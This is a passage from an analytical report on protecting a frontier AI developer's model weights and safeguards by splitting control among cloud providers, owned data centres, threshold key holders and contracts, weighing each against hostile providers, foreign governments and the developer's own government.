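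A developer that uses several providers usually puts a full copy of the model with each, which is a good defence against withdrawal but makes theft more likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that each provider has a 2 percent chance of cutting the developer off in a given year and a separate 2 percent chance of leaking the weights. If the providers fail independently, the chance of being cut off by every provider in the same year falls from 2 percent with one provider to 8 in a million with three. But the chance of at least one leak rises from 2 percent to almost 6 percent, and a thief needs only one copy.

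The figure of 8 in a million also overstates the protection against withdrawal. If one provider stops serving the developer, the others may have no spare chips, and a model tuned for Google's chips needs work before it runs well on Amazon's. In May 2026 Anthropic was so short of computers that it rented them from a rival. A developer that lost its largest provider would probably keep operating, but with long delays and fewer customers.

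Splitting the safeguards between providers is cheaper than copying the model. A usage log and an alarm can run on ordinary computers instead of scarce AI chips, so a developer could run its model with one provider and immediately send each log entry to another. If the first provider later deleted an entry, the developer could find it in the second copy. The first provider could still stop entries from leaving, but that would trigger an alarm set to go off when the steady flow of entries is interrupted.

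Such a split works only if the two accounts are separate in practice. Many companies let employees sign in to Amazon's and Google's clouds through Microsoft's identity service. At such a company, an intruder with the actor tokens that Mollema found in 2025 might have got into all three clouds. The developer would need different administrators, or at least different logins, for the second log.

Splitting control among four American providers also gives little protection against the US government, which could bind them all with one order. A developer could add a European or Japanese provider, but courts in any country where a copy of the weights is stored can demand that copy.

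### Owned data centres

A developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider that could change its permissions, read its machines' memory or close its account. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with a smaller company, Fluidstack.

Even in a developer's own data center, another company's staff can get near the machines if that company owns the land, runs the cooling or repairs the servers. The developer also takes over the security work that its providers do now, and it may do this worse at first.

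Owning data centres protects a developer well against a hostile cloud provider but poorly against the government of the place where it builds. The developer can copy its model weights to another country in hours, but a new data centre takes years to build. A data centre also needs a power supply, which a government or local utility can cut off.

### Keys that need two holders out of three

Another approach is to divide an encryption key among several holders so that none of them can use it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a simple method in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

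Suppose the secret key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. The first holder gets the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10, the second gets the height at *x* = 2, which is 13, and the third gets the height at *x* = 3, which is 16. If the first and third holders combine their numbers, they find that the line rises by 6 over two steps, so its slope is 3. Subtracting 3 from 10 gives the key, 7. One holder alone doesn't know the slope and so can't work out the key. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that one holder's number reveals nothing about the key.

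If the holders combine their shares on one machine, whoever runs that machine gets the whole key. With newer methods, the whole key never exists in one place, because each holder does part of the decryption with its own share and sends only the result.

ICANN, which coordinates internet addresses, uses a scheme of this kind to protect a backup of one of the internet's most important keys. Seven volunteers from different countries hold shares, and five must take part to recover it.

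The benefit is easy to calculate if the holders are independent. All the figures here are invented. Suppose each of three holders has a 5 percent chance in a given year of wrongly releasing its share, because of theft, pressure or a mistake. If any two shares are enough, the chance of a wrongful release is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 percent. The first part covers the three ways in which exactly two holders can fail, and the second part covers all three failing.

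If there is also a 2 percent chance that a single legal order binds all three holders, the total risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7 percent. The order, a common-mode failure, accounts for nearly three-quarters of this remaining risk. The table compares rules. Its last column assumes that each holder has a 10 percent chance of being unreachable or refusing when the developer has a good reason to use the key.

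| Rule | Wrongful release, independent failures only | Wrongful release, including the legal order | Developer can't use its own key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single holder | 5% | 6.9% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 14.3% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.01% | 2.0% | 27.1% |

Requiring two of the three holders is the best compromise here. It beats a single holder on both secrecy and availability. Requiring all three would reduce the risk of wrongful release only from 2.7 to 2.0 percent, because the legal order would still bind everyone. It would also lock the developer out more than a quarter of the time.

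This kind of lockout happened in November 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of cryptographers. It had split the key to its election ballots among three trustees and required all three shares to unlock them. One trustee lost their share, so the society had to discard the election and vote again. For the new vote, it required only two of the three shares.

Placing the three holders in different countries reduces the risk of a wrongful release more than adding holders does. If a government order, still with a 2 percent chance, reaches only one holder, a wrongful release also requires at least one of the other two to fail. The chance of that is 9.75 percent, so the total risk of a wrongful release falls from 2.7 to about 0.9 percent.

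The law can undo much of this benefit. If the developer can demand the shares from holders abroad, an American court could order it to do so. The holders therefore need a right to refuse, but the developer's business then depends partly on their consent. Friendly governments also help each other, so an American prosecutor might ask Swiss or Japanese authorities to obtain a share, although that would take time and involve a second country's judges.

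Asking the holders to approve every use of the key would be impractical for a popular model. They could instead approve only rare events, such as restoring a backup or adopting a new version of the software, and leave routine releases of the key to an automatic service that checks attestations. No single administrator or provider could then get a weakened misuse filter approved.

The holders must also be able to judge what they approve. Three people who sign whatever the developer's engineers send them would satisfy the rule only formally, as the Pentagon's digital escorts did. A security firm, a university and a foundation would probably be better holders than three cloud companies, since at least one of them could afford a reviewer with no commercial interest in the decision.

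### What contracts can require

A contract can give a provider duties that the law doesn't. The most useful for a developer are duties to notify the developer of any demand for its data, refer officials to the developer first, and challenge orders in court. A penalty for giving in too easily would give the provider a stronger reason to resist demands.

Microsoft has made promises of this type. In 2020 it said it would challenge every government request for a business or public-sector customer's data where it had a lawful basis. In April 2025 it promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if Microsoft lost. These promises are valuable because they commit Microsoft publicly before a dispute begins. They also show the limit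 of any contract, since Microsoft promised to fight such an order but did not promise to disobey it.

A gag order overrides a provider's promise to notify the customer, and the developer may never find out that the provider broke its other promises about data. Contracts protect better against withdrawal of service, because a provider can't hide it. A long notice period and a duty to help move the data would have helped Parler or Nayara a great deal.

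### Project Nimbus

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for much more. In 2021, Israel signed the $1.2 billion Project Nimbus contract with Google and Amazon for cloud services for its ministries and armed forces. In October 2025, the *Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported on the contract's terms, based partly on leaked Israeli finance ministry documents.

According to the reports, Israel worried that a foreign court would order the companies to hand over its data and forbid them to tell Israel. The contract therefore required a signal disguised as a payment. Within 24 hours of handing over data, the company had to pay Israel a sum in shekels based on the telephone code of the country that received the data. The payment was 1,000 shekels for the United States, whose code is 1, and 3,900 shekels for Italy, whose code is 39. If the company was forbidden even to name the country,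 it had to pay 100,000 shekels.

According to the reports, Google and Amazon also could not suspend or restrict Israel's use of their services, even if Israel broke their ordinary terms of service, and would face financial penalties if they did.

Both companies denied doing anything unlawful. Google said it was "categorically wrong" to suggest that it would evade its legal obligations as an American company. Amazon said it had no process for getting around its duty to keep lawful orders confidential. The Israeli finance ministry said it was baseless to suggest that it made companies break the law. In these responses, none of the three clearly denied that the contract contained the payment clause, and no payment under it is publicly known.

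The payment clause probably would not work in an American court. A judge who had forbidden a provider to tell its customer about an order would probably treat a coded payment as a violation. The provider would then have to break either the contract or the law, and the penalties for defying a court are usually worse. An AI developer that copied the clause would also be asking its provider to commit an offence.

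The ban on suspension is more likely to hold up, because a provider can lawfully give up its own right to stop serving a customer but can't promise to ignore sanctions. The ban would protect a developer well from a provider that wanted to use a small breach of the rules as an excuse to suspend service, but it would also stop the provider from acting against a developer that had become dangerous. Microsoft could withdraw services from Unit 8200 in 2025 because it had kept the right to do so. A better clause would let the provider suspend service only after an independent arbitrator had examined the evidence, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

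Israel obtained these terms with a contract worth a small fraction of Anthropic's commitments. But bargaining power also depends on supply and demand. Israel could choose among several bidders for ordinary cloud services, whereas a leading AI developer competes with others for scarce chips.

### Three different opponents

The right way to split control depends on whom the developer fears. The table gives a rough judgement of each method.

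| Method | Hostile provider | Foreign government | Developer's own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud | Weak: the local operator has the same powers | Strong if staff, owner and software are all local; partial otherwise | Weak |
| Several providers | Strong against withdrawal; worse against theft | Useful only if the providers answer to different governments | Weak |
| Owned data centres | Strong | Strong if they are outside its territory | None |
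| Shared keys | Strong for stored weights | Strong if it can reach only one holder | Partial, and only if holders abroad can refuse the developer |
| Contracts | Moderate, since a court can enforce them | Weak: they give way to law | Very weak |

A hostile provider is the easiest case to defend against, and the developer can keep everything in one country. It needs key holders and a second copy of its logs that are both outside the provider's control. It can also rely on the courts, because a provider that steals weights or breaks a contract has acted unlawfully. The main expense is spare computing capacity.

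To protect against a foreign government, a developer has to split control across countries, and who owns the providers matters more than how many there are. A French developer worried about orders from the American government would be better off with one French-owned provider, even a less capable one, than with several American ones, though it would still be exposed through American chips and perhaps through software updates. An American developer that rents machines in another country can more simply keep its most valuable weights at home.

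The developer's own government can bypass all these arrangements by sending an order directly to the developer. The US Commerce Department did this in June 2026, and Anthropic switched off two models the same day. Anthropic had several providers, but the department did not go through any of them. If it has the legal power, a government can also order the developer to restart a model, change a filter or hand over a key, and can punish managers who refuse.

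Splitting control offers resistance to a government's demands only if it takes the decision away from the developer. If two of three key holders are abroad and may refuse, the developer can truthfully tell its government that it can't release the key alone. But the government could still forbid the developer to operate until the holders agreed, or treat the arrangement as an attempt to evade the law. It might also require an export licence before the developer sent weights or key shares out of the country. And the holders could refuse a justified demand, such as an order to repair a dangerous model, as easily as an abusive one.
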